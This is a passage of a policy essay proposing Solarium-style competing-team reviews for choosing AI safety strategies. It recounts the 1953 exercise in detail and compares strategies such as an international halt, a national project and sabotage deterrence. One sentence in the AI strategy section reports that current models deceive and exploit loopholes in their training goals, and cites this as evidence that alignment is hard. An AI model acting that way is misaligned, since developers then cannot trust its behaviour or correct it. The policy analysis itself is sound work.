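# Competing-team strategy reviews as a method for choosing AI safety strategies

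## What a competing-team strategy review is, and which AI safety choices it could inform

In a competing-team strategy review, separate teams each build the best case for an assigned strategy. The decider, meaning the person or body that commissions the review and can act on it, hears every case before choosing. In the best-known example, Project Solarium, three teams argued for three Cold War strategies before President Eisenhower in 1953. Governments have seldom repeated the exercise. US intelligence agencies and the US Army have more experience with competitive analysis, the wider practice of having rival teams answer the same question about what to do or what is true.

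The method may suit AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Researchers, companies and officials defend strategies for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) that no government could follow all at once.

### The parts of the method

Smith, Clayton and Bray (2025) analyzed the 1953 exercise in *Project Solarium*, a paper for Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, to see what a modern government could copy. They are British civil servants who want their own government to try it, so their account is sympathetic, but it is the clearest description of how the exercise worked.

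The process starts with a decider who wants an answer and has the power to use it. People around the decider then frame the options. Smith and colleagues recommend at least three distinct options, each matching a view that people in government or experts already hold. Including an option that nobody believes in, just to make the others look sensible, wastes the team assigned to it.

Each team takes only one option. In 1953 the team leaders believed in the options they were defending, and Smith and colleagues think this mattered because a believer will look harder for ways to make a plan work. Being assigned an option also lets an official argue for an unpopular course without seeming disloyal.

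Written terms of reference specify what each team must assume, argue and estimate. Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security assistant, wanted them to cover forces, money, casualties, timetables, relations with allies, world opinion and action by Congress. Such a list makes each team work out its strategy in detail, and the decider can then compare the finished plans item by item. The teams also work from the same documents and briefings, because otherwise the decider can't tell whether they disagree about strategy or have just read different things.

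The teams present together, on one day or on successive days, so that the decider can ask one team to respond to another's assumptions while both are in the room. Finally, staff turn the rival cases into one policy, which may borrow from several teams. The method is most fragile at this step, because a careless synthesis can blend incompatible plans into a compromise that no team defended and whose cost nobody estimated.

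Smith and colleagues write that Solarium was "not a talking shop", which points to the right test for a review. It succeeds if it changes or improves a decision, and fails if the decider still holds the same view for the same reasons, however lively the debate. Change is easier to observe, since historians can compare policy before and after. Improvement takes more judgement, because a review might improve a decision without changing the policy, if the decider now knows what the policy will cost and what evidence would justify dropping it. Smith and colleagues also count the education of senior advisers as a benefit, but by this test it counts only if it affects how those advisers later decide or carry out the policy.

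### Red teams, devil's advocates, war games and adversarial collaborations

Several other exercises use organised disagreement. A red team is a group told to find faults in a plan or estimate. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) says the team's job is to subject an organisation's plans and assumptions to "rigorous analysis and challenge". The team can finish this work without proposing an alternative, which leaves the original plan as the only developed option. The handbook does list finding alternatives among the uses of red teaming, but an alternative that comes up during a critique is much less developed than one with its own team, budget and timetable.

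A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever they believe. A University at Albany glossary (2019) uses the phrase "a designated dissenter" and traces the role to the Catholic Church, which appointed someone to raise objections to making a person a saint. *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* recounts how William Colby, then director of central intelligence, proposed a standing role of this kind for US intelligence after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. The weakness of the role is that everyone knows the advocate was assigned to object. The advocate argues against one proposal and need not favor an alternative.

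In a war game, people play the parties to a conflict and respond to events. The Ministry of Defence's handbook calls a group that adopts an adversary's viewpoint a "red cell", and warns that people often confuse it with a red team. AI policy already has exercises similar to war games. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series run by RAND, a US policy research organisation, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across cognitive work. Participants face an invented national security crisis and work with someone playing the National Security Advisor to understand it. They learn how a government might react under pressure, but nobody has to defend a long-term strategy against a team that has prepared a different one.

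In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find what evidence would settle the matter. They share one research project, whereas the teams in a strategy review work apart and try to win. Holloway (2025) credits the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with popularising adversarial collaboration in the late 1990s, and Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* recommends it to scholars as a way to uncover blind spots. It suits questions that evidence could answer, but many strategy questions can't be answered that way.

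### Strategy questions and estimate questions

Rival teams may have to answer a strategy question, about what their side should do, or an estimate question, about what the other side is doing or planning. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) gives examples of estimate questions: how many armed Taliban insurgents are in Kabul today, or how Israel is likely to respond to growth in Iran's nuclear capacity. The best-known American answers to such questions are National Intelligence Estimates, the intelligence agencies' agreed written judgements, which include predictions, dissenting views and statements of confidence.

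Choosing a strategy differs from making an estimate in two ways. The right choice depends partly on what the decision-maker is willing to give up and to risk, whereas the accuracy of an estimate doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. People can also often check an estimate later, but they never see how the rejected strategies would have turned out.

This changes what happens when someone assigns a team its conclusion. A team told to make the best case for an arms treaty can write a plan with inspections, costs and dates, which may not have existed before. A team told to make the best case that a rival is cheating can mostly just select evidence. Two such teams may leave the decider with two slanted readings and no better idea of the truth. Team B, the group of outside experts who challenged the CIA's estimates of the Soviet Union in 1976, worked on an estimate question, so its record isn't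 direct evidence of how well a strategy review would work.

The US Army's teaching version of competitive analysis covers both kinds of question. The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies' *Red Team Handbook* describes a "Team A / Team B" exercise in which separate teams each develop the best argument for one hypothesis or point of view. The teams all use the same format to present their argument, its logic, and the key assumptions and evidence. They rebut one another, and an independent jury of peers questions them and reports which case is strongest or what needs more research. The format is good at exposing assumptions, but it doesn't require a costed plan, and the jury may have no power to act on its verdict.

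The two kinds of question also overlap, because every strategy includes estimates. A plan for a treaty, for example, includes a guess about whether the other side will comply.

### Why AI safety strategy is a candidate

The strategies proposed for advanced AI are in practical conflict with one another. A government racing to build AI far beyond human ability can't credibly lead a worldwide halt. A country that relies on being able to sabotage its rivals' AI projects needs those projects to stay vulnerable, while a country with a secret national project needs it to be as secure as possible.

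Experts also disagree about the facts. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised discussions in which participants' estimates of when AGI would arrive "varied widely", though several noted that forecasts had shortened over time. There is as little agreement on how hard it is to align AI systems, or get them to behave as their developers intend. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes the AI company Anthropic as placing the difficulty of building safe advanced AI "anywhere on the spectrum from very easy to impossible".

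Governments usually handle that much uncertainty by trying something and correcting it. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that this will work here, because losing control of AI more powerful than people would be irreversible. RAND's *Research and Commentary* page similarly warns that strategists will have less time to adapt to AGI than they had with nuclear weapons. Some feedback does come early. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests treating today's problems with deception, and with models that find loopholes in their training goals, as evidence that alignment is hard. How far such evidence applies to much stronger systems is disputed.

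Late feedback is a reason to compare strategies on paper beforehand, but the comparison may not be accurate. A review produces plans and exposes assumptions, but if experts disagree because the evidence doesn't exist, even eloquent teams can't supply it. More modestly, a review might get something concrete out of a stuck argument. Fudan University's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), a summary of the RAND report of the same title (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), describes two camps, one insisting on rapid advance and the other treating AI as a threat to human existence. The RAND report aims to turn this polarised debate towards developing concrete strategies. A review's terms of reference require roughly the same of its teams.

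### The strategies in dispute in late 2026

The most detailed comparison of the options is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. The team openly favours a halt and warns that it may have misrepresented others' positions.

**An international halt.** The MIRI team wants governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. It expects the world to need a moratorium, possibly for decades. The strategy assumes that alignment is hard enough to need such a long pause, that governments can monitor the specialised chips that frontier AI depends on, and that rival powers will agree to stop. In 2025 the team conceded that the political will for a halt was missing, so its immediate request was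 to keep a future halt possible.

**Pacing, or agreed limits,** means slowing or staging frontier development so that safety work can keep up. In November 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for pacing, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Supporters have to assume that modest delays allow useful safety work, and that developers can measure capability well enough to know when a limit applies. They also need competitors to hold back, or a lead large enough that it doesn't matter if some don't.

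In a **centralised national project**, the US government takes over frontier AI development, keeps the technology from adversaries and tries to reach superintelligence first. The MIRI team based its description on writings by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and on earlier ones by Amodei. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no side on centralisation, notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called in 2024 for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The plan works only if the United States keeps a substantial lead, prevents theft and sabotage, controls AI systems that are speeding up AI research, and uses its advantage to create a stable international order without a war.

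**Private development with light regulation** is close to the existing arrangement in the United States. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a "hands-off" camp that opposes requirements on AI companies for fear of slowing innovation and letting China win. In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out a more safety-minded variant that would invest heavily in defensive technology. Both versions rely on competing companies to take enough care, and Buterin's also needs defence to keep pace with attack. The MIRI team doubts that it will for biological weapons, which look easier to make than to defend against. The team also expects governments to step in once private systems matter to national security.

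**Deterrence by threatened sabotage.** Hendrycks and colleagues propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a counterpart to nuclear deterrence. A state that bids for AI dominance can expect rivals to disable its project by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by striking data centres. Each side must therefore be able to see the other's progress and act before it becomes decisive. Security must be strong enough to keep AI models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to get in. In RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an analyst objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This objection applies more to physical strikes than to cyberattacks. The analyst also doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to act on, which is harder to answer because it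 applies to both kinds of attack.

**Resilience.** *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem harder to disrupt and developing counters to an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than trying to win the race or restrict it. The aim is for the country to ride out the transition whatever course it takes. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) adds that even modest advantages in resilience could compound into a competitive edge. The strategy suits a world where AI accidents are frequent but survivable and being first is not decisive. It would help much less if the main danger is a single, irrecoverable loss of control.

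The MIRI team rated four of these strategies against the harms it most wants to avoid. "Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or a lasting authoritarian regime.

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| National project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
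| Threatened sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are one team's judgements, and an advocate of the national project would fill in that row differently. The options also overlap, so a review would have to define them by how they differ. The MIRI team expects the actual outcome to be a mixture of them, and work to stop the spread of dangerous models would support both a halt and a national project.

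### Facts and values in one pair of options

Supporters of the halt and supporters of the national project disagree first about facts. The MIRI team believes that reliable alignment may take decades and that developers can't yet inspect the goals their systems acquire. If that is true, a lead of a year or two over China would help very little, because the winner would lose control of its own AI. A supporter of the national project has to believe that developers will solve alignment within that lead, and may also believe that China would cheat on any treaty.

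Each of these beliefs is a crux, meaning that changing it would change a person's view of the larger dispute. Proof that nobody can verify a halt would weaken the case for one, even for someone who fears extinction most. Someone whose worst fear is a world under autocratic rule would likewise have less reason to support the national project given strong evidence that alignment needs decades. Hastings-Woodhouse calls it essential to stop autocracies from using AI to dominate the world, but still wants a project's leaders to keep the option of abandoning the race if they find they can't run it safely.

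Some disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Two people could accept identical odds of extinction, war and tyranny under each plan and still choose differently, because one thinks permanent tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction and the other doesn't. They might also disagree about how much delay to new medicines is acceptable for a given cut in risk, or about whether one country may rightly impose its terms on the rest. Estimates can't settle these questions, so the decision-maker has to. The decision-maker also has more power over one option than the other. A US president could try to launch a national project, but could only seek an international halt, since other governments would have to agree to it. A fair review would therefore compare launching the project with seeking the halt, and would require the second team to say what the United States would do if the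 talks failed.

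## Project Solarium: three teams argue for three Cold War strategies in 1953

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953 after a campaign that attacked the previous administration's Cold War policy as defeatist. That policy, containment, meant holding Soviet power where it stood and waiting for it to weaken. John Foster Dulles, the new secretary of state, had instead talked about liberating countries already under Soviet control. Eisenhower had gone along with some of this but doubted that anyone could carry it out in full. He also thought the United States was spending more on defence than it could sustain. Smith and colleagues put 1952 defence spending at $45 billion, 68 per cent of the federal total.

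### From a conversation to terms of reference

On 8 May Eisenhower, Dulles and a few other officials discussed the problem in the White House solarium, or sunroom. *Solarium at 70* (Hudson, 2023), a study of how historians have interpreted the exercise, summarises an account of the meeting by Robert Bowie, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff under Eisenhower, and the historian Richard Immerman. In their account, Dulles argued that time was working against the United States. He wanted to draw a line that the Soviet Union could cross only at the risk of general war, and to win back lost ground. Eisenhower didn't think time was necessarily against the United States, and he thought some version of containment could work.

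Accounts differ on who thought of using teams. A teaching exercise from the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (2025) credits Eisenhower, who wanted "bright young fellows" to examine the alternatives and argue for them before the National Security Council (NSC), the president's main forum for foreign and defence policy. Cutler, the national security assistant, recalled in his 1966 memoir that Dulles sketched the alternatives and a group of advisers proposed the teams to the President. Either way, Eisenhower had stated his own view before the exercise began, which matters for judging what it achieved.

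The next day Cutler wrote down the plan, which was for each team to work on its alternative the way an advocate prepares a case for court. The *Memorandum of Discussion at the 144th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), published in the State Department's collection of diplomatic documents, *Foreign Relations of the United States*, records that on 13 May Eisenhower told the NSC it would judge the alternatives much as a court would. He also told the Council that he wanted a policy for the day when the Soviet Union would have enough atomic weapons to deal the United States a critical blow.

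Cutler asked for a panel of about five people, separate from the teams, to spend a week or so writing the terms of reference. Lieutenant General James Doolittle led this work. The panel also had the job of criticising the teams' rehearsals, so it could check whether they answered the questions it had set. The teams were available to advise the panel while it finished the terms, which gave them some chance to influence their own instructions.

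### Choosing and briefing the teams

A planning paper attached to Eisenhower's *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State* (1953) proposed members and reserves for each team, matched to the team's task. For Task Force A, which would argue for containment, the planners wanted people who knew the history of American and Soviet policy. For Task Force B, which would argue for a line backed by the threat of general war, they wanted experts on communist behaviour and nuclear weapons. For Task Force C, which would argue for rolling back Soviet power, they wanted people with imagination and experience of psychological and subversive operations.

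Of the proposed leaders, only George Kennan, the diplomat who had first formulated containment, ended up leading a team, Task Force A. Major General James McCormack, whom the planners had listed as an ordinary member, led Task Force B, and Vice Admiral Richard Conolly, a reserve choice, led Task Force C. Smith and colleagues describe the leaders as believers in their options. That description fits Kennan best and is harder to show for McCormack and Conolly, since neither was the first choice to lead. Each team had seven members by the time of the presentations.

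The teams worked at the National War College in Washington under Lieutenant General H. A. Craig, its commandant. They shared a small technical staff, including an adviser on logistics and another on costs. The planning paper proposed that the teams attend two days of joint briefings by the NSC staff, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), the CIA, the State Department and two boards dealing with military research and munitions. Outside experts could testify without learning what the project was. The planners suggested telling anyone who asked that the group was reviewing national security education.

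The original timetable gave each team two weeks to prepare a first version of its plan, which it would present to the panel on 13 or 14 June, and then ten days to respond to the panel's criticism before a second rehearsal. The work started in early June, later than the planners had hoped, and the teams gave their final presentations on 16 July. Even so, the exercise took about ten weeks from the conversation in the solarium.

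### How separately the teams worked

The documents do not fully support Smith and colleagues' claim that the teams worked independently, under instructions that kept the alternatives apart until a first run-through before the NSC. The planning paper attached to Eisenhower's memorandum called for "frequent plenary sessions" at which the teams would exchange ideas and learn about one another's work. At least one took place, since the list of documents in Foreign Relations of the United States' *United States National Security Policy* includes notes from a "First Plenary Session" on 26 June, almost three weeks before the presentations.

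Other evidence also suggests that the teams were in contact with one another. Eisenhower suggested that they go over their presentations together beforehand to avoid duplication. After the presentations, members told Cutler that they knew from six weeks' association that they could not agree. The staff summaries of the three cases also contain cross-references. Task Force B, for example, was willing to accept many of the other teams' concrete recommendations.

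The date of the first session helps reconcile some of this. If the teams began work in early June and first met formally on 26 June, they had two or three weeks to form their positions and then almost three more to adjust to their rivals. These records don't show how often the teams met after that or how much they talked informally. But a government that tried to copy Solarium by keeping its teams apart until the final day would depart from what Eisenhower's officials planned.

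### What the three task forces proposed

James Lay, the NSC's executive secretary, circulated staff summaries after the presentations, and team representatives approved them. His *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)* (1953) gives each task force's instructions and recommendations.

**Task Force A** had to assume that if the United States and its allies stayed strong for long enough, Soviet power would decline until it no longer threatened them. Under its strategy, the United States would resist Soviet expansion by force where necessary, even at grave risk of general war, but would try to keep any fighting local.

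Kennan's team went well beyond defending the existing policy. It thought the United States could now take the strategic offensive. Its boldest proposal was for the United States to negotiate for a reunified, democratic Germany with its own conventional forces. Foreign troops would leave, or at least pull back to enclaves that could be supplied by sea. The team hoped that a Soviet withdrawal from Germany would lead to others in eastern Europe. It also wanted the United States to lower import barriers, concentrate aid on countries able to build up their strength, and gradually stop rescuing France from its recurring crises. The team warned that Europeans saw totalitarian tendencies in American public life, and feared that this impression could cancel out much of the good the policy did abroad.

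**Task Force B** had to complete a line around the Soviet bloc and treat any military advance across it as the start of general war, in which the United States would use its full power to defeat the Soviet Union. The team looked for a tighter line around only the areas vital to American security, but every version gave up important bases or left large industrial resources to the Soviet Union. It therefore put the line along the bloc's current borders and filled the gaps left by existing alliances in the Middle East and South Asia. If local communists seized power in a country on the American side, the United States would decide its response at the time.

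McCormack's team saw this threat as a way to support existing policies. It expected the Soviet Union to become more defensive in response, and countries behind the line to feel safer and resist subversion better. The team also considered and rejected a preventive war, meaning an attack while the United States still had a wide lead in atomic weapons.

**Task Force C** had to find ways to weaken the Soviet bloc and stir up as much resistance inside it as possible, while accepting greater risks. The team concluded that the United States' position would worsen with time, and that the Soviet Union would be able to deal the country a destructive blow in about five years. It planned specific actions for those five years and broader ones for the seven after that. It set no end date for its ultimate aims, which included overthrowing the Communist government in China.

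The proposed early actions included a large expansion of covert operations, a ban on the Communist Party in the United States, and the capture of the Chinese island of Hainan by Nationalist troops from Taiwan. If the Korean War continued, the United States would use atomic weapons there and extend the air and sea war to China.

On three of the points that Cutler had wanted every plan to cover, the teams differed as follows.

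| | Task Force A | Task Force B | Task Force C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $40 billion a year in the long run, perhaps more; above current budget plans during the build-up | No total; steadier spending, but no long-term cut | About $60 billion a year in fiscal 1954 and 1955, falling below $45 billion by 1958 |
| Allies | Essential to the plan; consult them more and pressure them less | Seek their support, but allow them no veto | Likely to object, so reveal the full plan to them gradually |
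| Congress | Keep tax revenue near its 1953 level and lower tariffs | Pass a joint resolution backing the warning | Provide more money, raise taxes to match and introduce universal military training |

The costs of the three strategies are hard to compare. Task Force B gave no total, although it had access to a costing adviser. It argued only that its strategy would save money because the threat of general war would prevent small wars. Task Force C expected its strategy to be cheaper than the others eventually, but only after the United States had won the Cold War. All three teams thought the American economy could support heavy defence spending, and none offered the early savings Eisenhower wanted.

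### The teams refuse to combine their plans

Eisenhower set aside the whole day for the presentations. Cutler wrote in *Memorandum for the Record by the Special Assistant to the President* that Eisenhower wanted them to start at 8.30 in the morning, with two hours for each team and all questions held until the third team had finished. Eisenhower wanted as much time as possible for questions and worried that earlier questions would cut into the later presentations. The audience included the NSC, the civilian heads of the army, navy and air force, the Joint Chiefs and the director of the CIA.

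*Minutes of the 155th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, includes Cutler's notes on Eisenhower's response. Eisenhower said he had never attended a better staff presentation, and he thought the similarities between the three cases were more important than the differences. He also said that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one, and asked what the United States would do with a defeated Russia. He added that if the government demanded more from a free people over many years than they wanted to give, it would have to impose controls until the country became a garrison state. These remarks favoured Task Force A and counted heavily against Task Force C.

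Eisenhower then asked the teams to meet and combine the best features of all three presentations into a single policy. After he left, the teams told Cutler that they couldn't do it. Members were tired, and some had put off other commitments for too long, but they insisted that their differences were also fundamental, especially those between Task Forces A and C. They could compromise on a "watered-down position" but would not really agree with it. When Cutler reported this to Eisenhower, the President seemed "very put out" and left Cutler to work out what to do.

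Much of the disagreement was about the Soviet Union rather than American aims. According to Lay's summary of the discussion, Task Force C believed that the Soviet state would not collapse on its own but "must and can be shaken apart". Task Force A saw signs that it might evolve, and asked who would govern Russia if the United States won a war. Task Force B expected more Soviet aggression than Task Force A did. These were questions for intelligence estimates, and the teams had little evidence to answer them. Michael Gallagher, who studied Solarium's use of intelligence, found that the information was incomplete and inconclusive, as the CIA's director admitted at the time. The intelligence experts on the teams relied on their own speculation instead.

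So the exercise identified the central point of dispute but couldn't resolve it. Eisenhower's request was also awkward, because he had spent weeks having the teams build opposing cases and now wanted them to negotiate a joint policy at once. Their refusal may have been useful to him, since a compromise written by tired advocates could easily have hidden the disagreement about Soviet intentions that he most needed to see.

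### From the staff summaries to NSC 162/2

The merging fell to Cutler and the NSC staff. They wrote the summaries that Lay circulated, and the NSC scheduled a discussion of them for 30 July. By that date the staff had also prepared a "Proposed New Basic Concept" with five recommendations. The historian William Pickett, whose request helped to get the Solarium papers declassified, matched each recommendation to a team:

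- From Task Force A came a strong retaliatory force with defences at home, support for self-reliant friendly nations centred on Germany and Japan, and tighter limits on foreign aid.
- From Task Force B came a public warning about areas where a Soviet advance would mean general war.
- From Task Force C came limited aggressive action against Soviet-dominated areas within the free world.

This draft looks much like the compromise that the teams had refused to write. The NSC's Planning Board spent the following months turning it into a policy, while the Joint Chiefs argued for a rapid military build-up and Treasury Secretary George Humphrey and Budget Director Joseph Dodge said that the country couldn't afford one. The Joint Chiefs had meanwhile carried out a separate study of military structure and strategy, which Bowie later cited as one of several influences on the result besides Solarium.

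On 29 October the NSC adopted the paper with amendments as NSC 162/2, the main statement of Eisenhower's "New Look" strategy. The New Look relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack because they cost less than large conventional forces, and it aimed to contain communism where it already ruled rather than defeat it outright. The *Memorandum of Discussion at the 168th Meeting of the National Security Council* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1953) records that Cutler had to defend the paper against complaints that it lacked sharpness and new content.

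By then, most of Task Force C's programme was no longer in the paper. One amendment stated that the United States did not aim to dictate the Soviet Union's internal political and economic organisation. But the paper did not completely rule out aggressive action. Dulles told the meeting that this worried some of his staff, and gave the example of an assault on Hainan, which Task Force C had proposed in July. He accepted the wording as long as the NSC would consider any such operation first.

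### Did Eisenhower make a better choice?

Solarium's high reputation is fairly recent. Its documents stayed secret for more than thirty years, Eisenhower left it out of his memoirs, and no president is known to have repeated it. Congress created the best-known imitation, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission of 2019. Hudson shows that historians discovered the exercise in the 1980s, when newly opened archives were leading many of them to think much better of Eisenhower as a strategist. His reputation and Solarium's then reinforced each other.

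In 1982, John Lewis Gaddis, a leading Cold War historian, described Solarium as an elaborate exercise for considering the available options and choosing the most suitable one. He judged Eisenhower's strategy coherent and mostly careful in matching ends to means, but that doesn't establish that Solarium produced the strategy.

Historians disagree about which team won. Kennan said that Eisenhower had approved his team's concept, and Gaddis later wrote that historians broadly accept this. H. W. Brands and Campbell Craig think that Task Force B made the most important contribution. Pickett sees contributions from all three teams. Smith and colleagues count clarity as one of the method's strengths, since the decider can show which strategy he has selected and which he has rejected. Solarium is a weak example of that strength because specialists with access to the documents still disagree about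 what Eisenhower selected.

The exercise also probably did not change Eisenhower's mind. He defended containment against Dulles on 8 May, before the teams existed, and adopted a version of it in October. The historian Hal Brands, who admires Solarium as a way to test policies under pressure, thinks the President basically knew what he wanted. Immerman goes further, saying that Eisenhower "stacked the deck" to get the result he wanted. As Hudson notes, Immerman's evidence is circumstantial, and it varies in strength.

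Part of it concerns Paul Nitze, NSC-68's main author. That document set out the Truman administration's more militarised version of containment. Bowie and Immerman contend that Nitze was the first choice to lead Task Force A and that Eisenhower was behind his rejection. The planning paper attached to Eisenhower's memorandum doesn't show this, because its list, drafted on 18 May, already has Kennan as chairman and Nitze as an ordinary member. Nitze was not on the team that presented in July, which fits Immerman's account. But when Eisenhower approved a list of members in May, everyone understood that some of them might be unable to serve.

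The evidence about Task Force C is stronger. Andrew Goodpaster, an army officer on that team who later became Eisenhower's staff secretary, said in 1982 that the President had put him there to moderate its recommendations. His account is first-hand, but he gave it almost thirty years after the event. If he was right, at least one member of the rollback team was there to restrain the case he was supposed to be making. He seems to have had limited success, since the team proposed atomic weapons in Korea and the capture of Hainan.

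The choice of options also limited what Eisenhower could learn. Officials had considered a Task Force D to argue for preventive war, but quietly dropped the idea early on. There were good moral reasons not to have a team argue for a surprise nuclear attack. The historian Melvyn Leffler points out that no team argued for détente, a deliberate easing of tension with Moscow, either. The Soviet dictator Joseph Stalin had died in March 1953, and Task Force A noticed a more conciliatory tone in Soviet policy. It advised the government to prepare serious negotiating positions, and its plan for Germany was a step in that direction. Bowie and Immerman observe, however, that Kennan's more radical ideas on Germany received the least attention. A team assigned to argue for détente would have had to say what the United States could offer, what it should demand in return and how it would respond to cheating.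 Eisenhower never saw such a plan, so Solarium can't show that containment was better than a settlement.

Other critics look at how the New Look turned out. H. W. Brands argued in 1989 that the strategy soon ran into trouble as the Soviet Union built up its own nuclear forces. In his view, Eisenhower let the policy drift and made nuclear threats over minor stakes, such as the islands of Quemoy and Matsu near the Chinese coast. Brands also complained that Task Force B never made clear where its line ran. The complaint is partly fair, because although Lay's summary does define the line, the team left the President to judge whether an incident was serious enough to count as crossing it. Ionut Popescu, in a 2017 book on American grand strategy, points out that defence costs kept rising, the opposite of what Eisenhower intended. Popescu blames Eisenhower's confidence that he could predict how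 economic growth, military spending and deficits would affect one another.

Hudson answers Popescu by citing historians who see Solarium mainly as a way to influence officials and agree on principles, and who consider the final policy document less important. That is a fair reading of some of the evidence, but it weakens the case for Solarium as a method of choosing strategies, because if the exercise isn't to blame for the New Look's failures, it can't be credited with its successes either.

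The best evidence that Solarium improved the choice of strategy is the retreat from liberation. The political scientist Glenn Snyder wrote in 1962 that the decision not to adopt any of the third alternative ended that policy, which Republicans had promoted heavily in the 1952 campaign. Valerie Adams, in a later book on Eisenhower's expert panels, argues that the administration used Task Force C's conclusions to counter demands for tougher military action. Liberation was easier to drop once somebody had worked out that it would cost $60 billion a year and might mean a wider war in Asia. But Eisenhower already had doubts about liberation, so Solarium probably did more to help him defeat the option than to judge it.

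### What the officials learned and whether they agreed

The case that Solarium left Eisenhower's officials better informed is stronger. In 1967 Goodpaster recalled that it was meant to deepen the understanding of senior advisers, some of whom had very little experience of national security. Kennan thought its most useful effect was to make officials in Washington re-examine what they had been doing. Gallagher calls the result "productive dissent". He accepts that the teams failed to agree, which left the Planning Board with an unenviable job, but he argues that the exercise slowed the administration down and made everyone's assumptions easier to see. The staff summaries support him on the last point, since they show that Task Force A assumed time was on the United States' side and Task Force C feared it was not.

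Most of the testimony comes from people who took part, and it became more enthusiastic as Solarium became famous. By 1982 Goodpaster was describing it as Eisenhower's way of creating "a single controlling idea" for the whole administration. Two other team members, Charles Bonesteel and Harold K. Johnson, said hardly anything about it when army interviewers spoke to them in the early 1970s, although the papers were still secret then.

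Dulles's change of position is the clearest sign that this understanding affected later decisions. In May he wanted a fixed line and active rollback, but in October he passed on his staff's worries about aggressive operations, supported the emphasis on nuclear retaliation and argued against moving troops too quickly. Solarium may have contributed to this change, but so may five months of running American diplomacy and working for a president who disagreed with him.

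Bowie said that Eisenhower wanted officials to hear the arguments and then hear him say, "This is the way it's going to be." There was still a serious argument in October 1953, but the historian Douglas Kinnard found broad agreement on the New Look within the administration by 1954.

The draft called for a strong military posture with emphasis on massive retaliation, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to change this to a posture "to include emphasis on" it. Admiral Robert Carney, the chief of naval operations, explained that the original wording gave priority to one kind of force. He said the Chiefs could not reshape the other forces to match while American commitments abroad stayed the same. Humphrey answered that the Chiefs' wording would mean giving up on a new military policy, but Defense Secretary Charles Wilson sided with the Chiefs. All three men had attended the Solarium presentations in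 July.

Eisenhower kept the original wording. When Cutler asked whether the record should note the Defense Department's dissent, the President refused somewhat angrily, according to Foreign Relations of the United States. He said that the Chiefs were his advisers and that he made the decisions. If they later concluded that the policy was harming the nation's defence, they should tell him, and he would reconsider. The Chiefs complied, but there is little sign that Solarium had persuaded them. The exercise had not really given them a chance to argue this point, since no team had to explain which forces the country should cut to pay for the rest.

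Eisenhower's reaction to a later study shows how much his control of Solarium mattered to him. In 1957 the Security Resources Panel, a group of outside experts, produced what became known as the Gaither report. Eisenhower took little part in the panel's work and supervised it far less closely than he had Solarium. Its findings leaked to Congress and the public, which dismayed him and made him doubt the panel's value. The episode shows why a president might prefer to hear such arguments in private, but it can't show that rival teams work better than a single panel, because the two exercises also differed in secrecy and in the President's involvement.

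Privacy also kept congressional leaders from hearing the case for the alternatives, even though Congress had to fund the new strategy. After the Solarium presentations, Eisenhower wanted to consider a version for these leaders. Conolly told Cutler that he would have to remove 90 per cent of his own material, and McCormack said that he would have to censor the basic idea of drawing a line around the Soviet bloc. Eisenhower gave up the plan.

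## Team B: outside experts challenge the CIA's estimates in 1976

In 1976 the CIA gave three panels of experts access to its secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces and asked them to write their own assessments. Government analysts were already preparing that year's National Intelligence Estimate on the subject. The organisers called these analysts the A Team and the panels the B Teams. "Team B" usually refers to the panel on Soviet objectives, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. That panel concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

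Unlike Solarium's teams, the B Teams had estimate questions to answer, so later evidence could show, at least in part, who was right.

### How the critics got their experiment

By 1976, the quarrel over the estimates was about ten years old. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE*, a history based on declassified files, traces it to the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union began adding long-range missiles faster than US intelligence had expected. The Office of National Estimates, a small body that worked alongside the CIA, wrote the estimates. It preferred an agreed text and put dissenting views in footnotes. In 1966, a State Department planner suggested that a group of "wise men" re-examine Soviet intentions. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House aide, dismissed the idea as "another Gaither panel", because the Gaither group had greatly overestimated Soviet nuclear strength in 1957.

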